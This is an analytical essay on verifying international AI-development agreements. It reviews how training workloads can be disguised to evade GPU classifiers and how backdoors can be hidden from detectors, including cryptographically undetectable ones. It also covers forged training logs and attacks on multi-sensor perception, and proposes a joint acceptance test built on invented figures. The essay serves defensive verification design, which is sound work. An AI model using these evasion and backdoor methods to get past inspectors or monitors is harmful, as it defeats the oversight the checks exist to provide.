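Rahman and Tajdari tried to evade their own workload classifier because, they say, nobody had yet done this systematically. They ran 162 workloads 1,404 times on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to data-centre hardware. In 421 of the runs, they disguised training as something else. Across all runs, the classifier judged 98.2% of 30-second stretches correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training stretches and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training.

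A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is high for a test that runs all day. The classifier runs every half-minute, or 2,880 times a day, so it would wrongly flag a compliant chip nearly 90 times a day, although the errors probably cluster in a few kinds of workload. An inspector would have to wait for many flags before raising an alarm, so an evader could trigger some without being caught.

The disguises fall into 20 families. Some vary how hard the chip works or reduce the memory it uses. Others imitate a different kind of job, mix training with answering queries, or spread the training over several chips. For two of the families, the evader could see the classifier's internals.

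Inspectors will sometimes face a disguise they have never seen. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on ordinary workloads and other families of disguise, then tested it on the family they had left out.

| Type of disguise | Families | Average detection when unseen |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, without access to the classifier | 14 | 93.8% |
| Several chips, without access to the classifier | 4 | 99.9% |
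| Full training, with access to the classifier | 1 | 87.4% |
| Training a small adapter, with access to the classifier | 1 | 42.6% |

The classifier detected an average of 95.2% across the 18 families made without access, but it did poorly on some of them. It detected only 59.1% of one family, which kept the chip's utilisation low.

### Disguises that outlast one version of the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari developed the disguises over five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier, then retrained it on examples of them. The table shows how often three versions of the classifier detected each round's new disguises. The original version was not trained on any disguises.

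| Round | Original version | Previous round's version | Retrained version, on families left out of its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, with access to the classifier | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After the classifier trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise 100% of the time in every round. But inspectors can only retrain it on disguises they have already discovered or thought of themselves.

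The third round's disguises worked about equally well on two versions of the classifier, even though the newer one had been through two rounds of retraining on other disguises. This suggests a shared weakness, but we cannot tell from the ranges whether the two versions missed the same runs.

Round five comes closest to a transfer test. The evader tuned the disguises to the fourth-round classifier. The classifier that replaced it, trained without the family it was tested on, still missed 57% of the disguised adapter training and 13% of the other family. A stolen classifier can therefore remain useful to an evader after the inspectors have replaced it.

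The 57% could be too high or too low as an estimate of transfer between two parties' classifiers, because the successor was not built separately. It was the same type of model as its predecessor, with nearly the same features and the same examples of ordinary workloads, which makes it more likely than a rival's classifier to fail in the same places. But it had also trained on related disguises that a rival might never have seen, which makes it less likely to fail.

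The paper's appendix compares four types of model, all trained on the same 166 features:

| Type of model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.21% |
| XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors | 98.14% |
| Support vector machine | 96.19% |
| Logistic regression | 89.81% |

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that their main findings don't depend on the type of model, because the two best perform about equally well. But similar accuracy doesn't show whether the models make the same mistakes, and the appendix doesn't compare their errors. The random forest and XGBoost each get just under 2% of stretches wrong, so the share they both get wrong could be anywhere from zero to 1.79%. If their errors were independent, that share would be about 0.03%.

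Rahman and Tajdari also did not try their disguises on a classifier that somebody else had built. Such a test looks feasible, since all their runs together took about 117 GPU-hours and they have published the code for the workloads. Another team could collect its own examples, choose its own features and train a classifier without seeing theirs. The two teams could then count how many disguises tuned to one classifier also got past the other.

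### Other ways to watch a chip

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests a verifier trained only on power readings from training runs of Llama language models. The verifier measures how far a new power trace is from those readings. Training runs of Qwen language models were close to the Llama runs, while inference (running a finished model) and the training of an image network were further away. Training BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary. The study used a single GPU and ordinary workloads.

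Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learns what permitted workloads look like, so an evader has to make a forbidden workload resemble one of them. To fool a verifier that recognizes only Llama training, the evader can use any disguise sufficiently unlike Llama training. The two methods might catch different disguises, but both use power draw, so a disguise that reshaped the power trace could affect both.

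*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an inspector sends a chip puzzles and times its replies. The method avoids the chip's own readings because an owner could forge them. A chip busy with something else answers more slowly. In one experiment, the puzzles took longer when the chip was also running a small language model, and longer still with a larger one.

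Another of their probes places a block of random data in the chip's fast memory and then, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that needs it. A slow reply suggests that another workload has pushed the data out.

None of these probes is a trained classifier, so adversarial examples in the usual sense do not apply to them. However, Monfared and colleagues describe them as heuristic indicators, not proofs, and the language models in their experiments were answering queries, not training. The probes can reveal that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but they would not show that a chip declared to be answering queries is really training.

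### Backdoors built to evade detectors

A developer who hides a backdoor in a model's weights may design it to evade the detectors inspectors are likely to use. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that tested both hiding backdoors and detecting them.

Each evading team trained 200 small networks to read handwritten digits. Every network had a backdoor that had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on the networks and scored each team by the most successful detector. They measured success by how well a detector ranked backdoored networks above clean ones, so guessing scores 50%.

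The best detector scored 94.1% against standard backdoors but between 49.3% and 54.2% against the three winning entries. MNTD, one of the three detectors, was trained on the submitted networks themselves and still did no better than chance. The other two were fixed, and a flaw in the scoring rewarded teams for pushing these detectors' scores below 50%, where an inspector could catch the backdoors by reversing the verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own evasive backdoors after allowing for this flaw.

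For the final round, the organisers used one of the winning methods to produce 500 backdoored networks and mixed them with 500 clean ones.

| Detector | Did the evading team's score depend on it? | Success in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD, which learns from a network's responses to test inputs | Yes | 49.8% |
| ABS, which searches for a trigger | No | 49.0% |
| Neural Cleanse, which also searches for a trigger | No | 60.3% |
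| The three best detectors that teams entered | No | 99.7–100% |

The evasion also worked against two detectors that were not used in the scoring and that work differently from MNTD. An agreement that relied on all three older detectors would have gained little over using just one. But the best new detectors caught almost everything. At least two of them came from teams that had developed ways to classify a network directly from its weights, without looking for a trigger or testing the network's responses.

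Mazeika and colleagues do not say how many labelled examples of these backdoors the final-round teams could learn from. If the teams had many, their near-perfect scores may resemble the 100% that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reached on disguises it had already seen.

The new detectors also had the advantage of coming last, so the evaders could not respond to them. Inspectors might gain the same advantage by keeping copies of a model's weights and retesting them as detectors improve. But an evader who expected detectors that read weights could train the backdoor to avoid those too. Such detectors might also share a weakness. The method in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) also relies on the weights alone, so teams that never communicated may be looking for the same traces.

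### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better detectors will not help against some backdoors if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their setting, a dishonest developer produces a network together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a small change to any input and reverse the network's verdict on it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*,

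P(*D* flags a backdoored network) ≈ P(*D* flags an honest network)

where the difference is too small to be of any use. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

This definition also covers groups of detectors, because running several efficient tests and combining their verdicts is itself an efficient test. Suppose five teams each write an efficient test and the inspectors flag any network that fails at least one. If the group flags 9% of honest networks, it will also flag 9% of backdoored ones. More teams or more varied methods would not change this.

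The strongest version of the result lets the inspectors see all the weights and the training data. It concerns a simple kind of network, which classifies an input *x* as

sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest developer draws *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and trains only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest one chooses a secret key *k* and draws the *g*ᵢ so that every *g*ᵢ · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half, though the *g*ᵢ look random to anyone without *k*. Adding *k* to the input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum, which changes the verdict.

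The proof needs several conditions:

- Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, must be too hard to solve efficiently. Some modern encryption relies on the same assumption.
- The network must have a single hidden layer of random features. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version for another one-layer network, based on a different hard problem.
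- The developer must control the random numbers used in training.

Networks used in practice have many layers, and developers train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive further training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof also relies on the weights having a known random distribution, which makes clear what a network without a backdoor looks like.

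*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to other networks using a cryptographic method for making programs unreadable, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes that method as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a backdoor that no test could find, even with unlimited computing power.

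Goldwasser and colleagues prove a much broader result for inspectors who can only submit inputs and see outputs. In that case, a developer can hide an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, as long as one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The backdoored network checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes its verdict only if the signature is valid. Without the secret signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. Inspectors who could read the weights might notice the signature check, which is a reason to give them that access.

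The parties could also try to prevent such backdoors. Inspectors could supply the random numbers, or the parties could generate them jointly, and the developer could then prove that it had trained the network as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also requires a standard training method, which a frontier developer may not want to use.

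Some backdoors cannot be protected this way. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker cannot avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model could not learn it either.

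Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The argument covers working out the trigger rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists, and the defender first has to obtain examples of triggers. It also covers only poisoned labels, whereas under an agreement the evader may be the developer, who also controls the random numbers and the weights.

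### Re-running a training log

In proof-of-learning, a verifier re-runs parts of a developer's training log and does not use a trained classifier. Whether several such verifiers fail together depends on how the evader falsified the log.

Suppose a log has 1,000 stretches, 50 of them false, and a verifier re-runs 20 at random. It will miss all the false ones about 35% of the time. If a second verifier picks its own 20 at random, both will miss all the false ones only about 13% of the time. Because the verifiers choose independently, their failures are independent even if they use identical software.

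This calculation assumes that a false stretch fails when a verifier re-runs it. But the verifier can't demand an exact match. Different models of GPU give slightly different results for the same calculation, a property that Monfared and colleagues use to identify the type of chip. A verifier therefore has to accept a stretch if

‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ δ

where *W* is the set of weights in the log, *W*′ is the set that the verifier obtains, and δ is the permitted difference. An evader who can construct false stretches that stay within δ will pass however many of them the verifier re-runs. Every other verifier that uses the same comparison will pass them too.

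*SciCheck* cites attacks that produce acceptable logs with less work than honest training. The scheme can therefore be beaten, but these attacks don't measure how often the same log would beat different versions of it. Under an any-alarm rule, the verifier with the smallest δ would determine which logs pass, and the others would add little beyond their extra samples. A smaller δ would also cause more false alarms, because honest logs vary too.

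### What it costs to disguise training

Attacks on photographs may be a poor guide to how well evaders can disguise workloads, because disguising training may require slowing it down, while an attacker who alters a picture gives up almost nothing.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) treat delay as a form of protection. A large training run typically takes about 100 days, and they assume a developer would want to finish within 18 months. They would consider it "effectively safe" if monitoring forced an evader to take three years or more, because the rest of the field would have moved ahead by then.

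A rough calculation shows how much a disguise might delay training. In one family of disguises, Rahman and Tajdari ran 2 to 20 batches of ordinary inference for every training step. A training step takes about three times as much computation as a batch of inference, so with *N* batches per step, the same chips would take about (3 + *N*)/3 times as long to finish the same training.

| Inference batches per training step | Time for a run that normally takes 100 days |
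|---|---|
| 2 | 167 days |
| 5 | 267 days |
| 10 | 433 days |
| 20 | 767 days |

With 10 batches, the run would still finish within 18 months. Delaying it enough to meet Seferis and Fist's standard would take about 30 batches. An evader with spare chips could also avoid the delay by using more chips. A company that already serves users has to answer their queries anyway, so the extra computation would not be wasted. Rahman and Tajdari call the economics of such disguises unviable for the largest models, but they leave measuring the cost of evasion to future work.

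The disguise also gave limited protection, since the classifier detected this family 87.3% of the time without having seen it before. It did better when training was spread over several chips, as any very large run must be. The most successful disguise hid the training of a small adapter, which takes far less computation than building a new model. Physical constraints therefore seem to help most with the large runs that Baker and colleagues want to verify. But Rahman and Tajdari tested no more than eight chips at a time, and none of their multi-chip disguises exploited the classifier's internals.

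These constraints make each verifier harder to fool, but they do not make verifiers fail separately and may make them more likely to fail together. If energy use is the hardest sign of training to hide, every well-built classifier is likely to rely on it, so spreading out the energy use might fool them all.

Ambiguous signals could also cause shared errors. Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of computation to data moved, a standard way to characterise a workload, in 286 inference set-ups. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. Separately built classifiers that relied mainly on this ratio would confuse the same workloads.

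An invented example shows the two effects separately. Suppose that, without physical constraints, half of all disguises fool the first verifier and 30% of those also fool the second, so 15% get past both. With constraints, only 5% fool the first, but 80% of those also fool the second, so 4% get past both. The constraints make the pair much safer, but the second verifier now stops only 20% of the disguises that fool the first, down from 70%.

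Results on malware give some evidence that practical constraints don't eliminate transfer. Demetrio and colleagues altered malicious programs while keeping them working, and commercial antivirus engines made about a quarter fewer detections. But an attacker gives up much less by changing a file than by slowing down a training run, so we can infer little from this figure about how often disguised workloads would transfer.

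The argument that evasion takes physical resources also does not extend to weights. The evading teams in Mazeika and colleagues' competition had to keep their backdoors working, and they still reduced the detectors to chance performance. Hiding a backdoor mainly takes extra work during training, and the finished model need not run any more slowly.

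## Verifiers that measure different things

Verifiers trained differently still examine the same evidence. An agreement could instead have each verifier measure something different, include checks that use no trained model, or keep part of the inspection unpredictable.

### Two readings instead of one

Suppose two classifiers read the same power trace, the record of how much electricity a chip draws from moment to moment. If an evader can make a training run's trace match that of a permitted workload, neither classifier can tell the two apart, however different their designs. A partial match is more realistic, but it still removes evidence from both classifiers.

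Chips that train a model together must exchange updates, and smoothing the power trace does not hide those exchanges from a classifier that reads the traffic between chips. Rahman and Tajdari give this extra traffic as a reason why training was harder to disguise on several chips than on one.

The two readings also need to reach the inspectors separately. Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals include both power draw and data traffic to and from the chip, but the same monitoring software supplies them all, so an evader who could forge its output could forge all nine at once. A meter at the wall would still show the real power draw. Rahman and Tajdari used one to check the accuracy of the reported power for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, though they weren't looking for forgery.

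### One object that fools two sensors

Research on self-driving cars shows how well different sensors withstand a deliberate attack. Many of these cars combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. A sticker can change what a camera records but has little effect on LiDAR, so an attack on one sensor should leave the other working.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that both a camera network and a LiDAR network would miss. They altered the shape of everyday objects because shape affects the camera image and the laser readings. An attack succeeded only if both networks missed the object, which is a joint failure under the any-alarm rule.

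The researchers paired each of two camera networks with each of two LiDAR networks, making four pairings. They tested each object in 100 recorded driving scenes where the pairing always detected the unaltered version.

| Object | Missed by both networks |
|---|---|
| Traffic cone, altered to fool the pairing | 100% |
| Bench, altered to fool the pairing | 100% |
| Toy car, altered to fool the pairing | 91–97% |
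| Toy car, altered to fool a different pairing | About 75% on average |
| Traffic cone with random changes of similar size | 8% |

The attacker had full knowledge of the networks in the first three rows. Each pairing shares one network with two of the other three, so most of these tests changed only the camera network or only the LiDAR network. The 75% figure therefore probably overstates transfer to completely new networks.

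Cao and colleagues also printed a small version of the altered cone and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR on a model road. Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions. A second pair, with a different LiDAR network, missed it at 17 but also missed an ordinary cone at 4.

Using different sensors gave almost no protection here because the attacker could affect both by changing one property, shape. The 8% for random changes also shows how misleading a test without a deliberate attack could be.

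A third sensor may not solve the problem. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a study that used a single object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar together. However, Khan, Islam and Hasan's *SoK* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found few that targeted several sensors at once and little testing in real conditions.

An attacker can instead deceive each sensor separately and make the deceptions agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this by adding a false car or pedestrian to both the camera image and the laser data. The detector reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). But the altered images may have contributed little, because the detector relied on PointPillars, which a review by Khan and colleagues lists among networks that use only laser data. Khan and Hasan also edited recorded data, so they did not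 show that an attacker could coordinate the two deceptions on a road.

The equivalent in an inspection would be to forge a power trace and a traffic log that both show the same permitted job. This takes more work than forging only one, and the timing of the two records must match.

### Combining sensors into one verdict

A self-driving system often feeds several sensors into one network, which produces a single verdict. Adding a sensor to such a system can add a weakness. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* by simulating an object on a vehicle's roof. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the vehicle or reported one that was not there. The table gives success rates on two driving datasets.

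| Detector | Target of the attack | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR combined | LiDAR | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera and LiDAR combined | Camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR combined | Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR combined | None (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |

Adding a camera made attacks on the LiDAR much less successful. But an attacker who targeted both sensors did slightly better on KITTI, and much better on Xenith, than against LiDAR alone. On Xenith, targeting only the camera was almost as effective as targeting both.

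Other work supports this. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents an attack on combined camera and LiDAR detectors that uses only the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar. Disturbing the camera image severely reduced the models' performance, while disturbing the radar data usually had much less effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models relying heavily on the camera. They attacked only one sensor at a time, so the results don't show what a joint attack would achieve.

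These results do not apply directly to separate verifiers under an any-alarm rule, because fooling the camera would not cancel an alarm from the LiDAR. An agreement should therefore let each verifier raise an alarm before any system combines the readings.

Verifiers that each judge a single measurement can miss a contradiction between measurements. A chip's power trace might look normal for a chip answering queries, while its traffic looks normal for an idle chip. Each verifier would pass its own reading, even though no permitted workload produces both together. Inspectors could add a check that raises an alarm for such contradictions but cannot overrule the other verifiers' alarms.

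### Whether one disguise is enough

Separate measurements help only if the evader can't satisfy both with one action. Some ways of hiding a training run would affect power and traffic together, and others would affect only one:

| Evader's action | Signs of training in the power reading | Signs of training in the traffic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Train slowly, mixed with permitted work | Weaker | Weaker |
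| Add other calculations to smooth the power draw | Weaker | Mostly unchanged |
| Exchange updates between chips less often | Mostly unchanged | Weaker |
| Forge the chips' own readings | Hidden, unless inspectors use an outside meter | Hidden, unless inspectors use a separate network tap |

Whether the same method fools both verifiers could decide whether evasion is worthwhile. Suppose an evader must make a 100-day training run three times as long to fool the power verifier and four times as long to fool the traffic verifier. If slowing down fools both, the run takes 400 days and the power verifier adds no protection. If each verifier requires its own disguise and the delays multiply, the run takes 1,200 days, which is longer than the three years that Seferis and Fist would consider effectively safe.

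### Checks without a trained model

A verifier can re-run part of the declared computation, as in proof-of-learning, without using a trained model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an outside party could do this with much less computing power than the original run used. In 2025 it estimated that the method was one to five years away.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for customers of companies that keep their models private. The customer's software repeats a block of the work inside a protected part of a processor, then compares the results with the company's record. The check allows small numerical differences, as proof-of-learning does, and also compares hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data that would almost certainly change if the data did. The company calculates the hashes itself, but after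 handing them over it can't change its records to suit the blocks the customer chooses to check.

Adversarial transfer between classifiers depends on patterns that separately trained models have in common. A re-run has no learned patterns to exploit, so the transfer rate between two classifiers gives no direct evidence of how secure a re-run is.

Ghanem likewise argues that fixed tests and formal proofs do not share the blind spots of learned verifiers, at least for the faults those tests and proofs cover. A re-run checks whether the chips did the declared work, but not whether that work was allowed, and it can't find undeclared work. Judging the declared code and data might still require a trained model. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to deceive partial re-runs is an open research problem.

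A re-run and a classifier can still make a strong pair, because hiding from one may expose the evader to the other. In the earlier log of 1,000 stretches, re-running 20 at random had about a 35% chance of missing all 50 false ones. Suppose the chips were training during those 50 stretches, but the log records them as only answering queries. To fool a power classifier, the evader might spread the same training thinly across 500 stretches. If re-running a stretch exposes any training in it, the chance that 20 random re-runs miss all 500 is below one in a million.

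This is an example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described. It comes from what the two verifiers measure, so nobody has to train them to differ.

### What the inspectors can keep secret

Hiding a verifier from the evader makes it harder to fool. The disguises that worked best against Rahman and Tajdari's classifier were designed with access to it. Rahman and Tajdari call such access a "disaster scenario" equivalent to stealing the classifier from the inspectors. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, objects made for a detector trained on one collection of scenes succeeded 35% to 50% of the time against that detector, but only 17% to 18% of the time on the other collection.

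Rival states may refuse a verifier they can't examine. A sealed device in a data centre might be used to steal models, and a secret classifier might wrongly flag an honest state or overlook its rival's violations. If the agreement lets both sides inspect the verifiers, an evader gets the details without stealing anything, so evaders will normally be fully informed.

This argument is strongest for equipment that one state installs in another's data centres. Each state might still use a private classifier at home on data that both sides had agreed to release. An alarm could then trigger a re-run that both sides can check, so the accused state would not have to trust the secret classifier. However, the classifier might not stay secret. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system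 for rival states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which covers the same design, assumes in the hardest case that both states have the world's most advanced cyberattack capabilities. The parties would be safer if they did not rely on secrecy and tested their verifiers as if the evader had copies.

Such an evader does not need a surrogate, so transfer rates matter less than whether any single disguise works on the whole group.

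Random selection can hide where and when a check will happen, even when everyone knows how it works. A comment in the online discussion of Cankaya's draft describes an arrangement in which the inspected party can't predict which network link the inspectors will sample, or when, so an evader may not know where to prepare.

If a share *q* of the work is false and inspectors check *n* random parts, they miss every false part with probability of about

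(1 − *q*)ⁿ

This assumes that the check always recognises a false part when it examines one.

| Share of the work that is false | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling is therefore good at finding large violations and poor at finding small ones. A small false section can still matter a great deal, so sampling alone may not meet the stated aim of Cankaya's design, which is for evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. For example, an evader might replace the model's weights at one point in the log with weights from an undeclared training run. If this falsifies only one stretch in 1,000, 20 random checks will miss it 98% of the time. Inspectors could reduce the risk by always re-running the stretches where the weights changed most.

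The inspected party must also commit to its records before it learns which parts the inspectors will check, and neither side should control the selection. The two sides could make the selection by combining a secret random number from each.

Inspecting randomly chosen moments of a training run doesn't help if a disguise fools the classifier at every moment.

### An acceptance test for three verifiers

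Before relying on a group of verifiers, the parties could have independent testers try to defeat it. Suppose verifier A classifies readings from a power meter, B classifies traffic from a network tap, and C re-runs random parts of the declared work. The test might proceed as follows:

1. The testers, who built none of the verifiers, receive full copies of all three.
2. They collect 1,000 honest workloads and 200 violations that every verifier catches when undisguised.
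3. They disguise each violation in four ways: once to fool A, once to fool B, once to fool C, and once to fool all three together. The disguised workload must still train the model.
4. They submit every honest workload and every disguised violation to all three verifiers. C draws a new random sample each time.
5. They record each verdict and how much longer the disguise makes the training take.

The results below are invented.

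| Target of the disguise | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by C | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 35% | 1% |
| All three | 40% | 35% | 30% | 18% |

If the testers had attacked only one verifier at a time, they would have found that 1% to 5% of violations got past the whole group. An attack on all the verifiers at once gets 18% past the group, even though it fools each verifier less often than an attack aimed only at that one.

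If the verifiers failed independently under the joint attack, all three would miss only 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.30, or 4.2%. When the miss rates differ, the testers can calculate the effective number using the geometric mean of the rates, which here is the cube root of 0.042, or about 0.35. The effective number is then ln 0.18 / ln 0.35, or about 1.6.

The testers should also count the violations for which at least one disguise worked on the whole group, since an evader can choose the best disguise. Suppose there are 40 such violations, or 20% of the total. The group is still better than C alone, which misses at least 35%.

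Some of these disguises may slow training so much that they are harmless. Suppose 28 of the 40 violations have a successful disguise that lets a 100-day training run finish within 18 months, while disguising any of the other 12 would make the run take more than three years. The joint miss rate for practical disguises is then 28 out of 200, or 14%.

The report must also include false alarms. If A flags 3% of the honest workloads, B flags 2% and C flags 0.5%, the group might flag 52 of the 1,000, or 5.2%. The parties would have to decide whether they could investigate that many without ignoring real alarms.

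They should set their limits before seeing any results. If they had set a 5% limit on the joint miss rate for practical disguises, this group would fail at 14%, even with a low transfer rate between individual verifiers or a higher effective number.

Passing would be weaker evidence, because a better attack might still succeed. Even if the verifiers jointly missed none of 200 randomly chosen violations, the true joint miss rate for the same attacks could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The parties would need to repeat the test whenever someone retrained a verifier or found a stronger attack.

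A group could also meet the limit with more verifiers than it needs. If practical disguises got past all three verifiers almost as often as they got past the best one alone, the other two would add false alarms but little protection, and the parties should not count them as extra safeguards.
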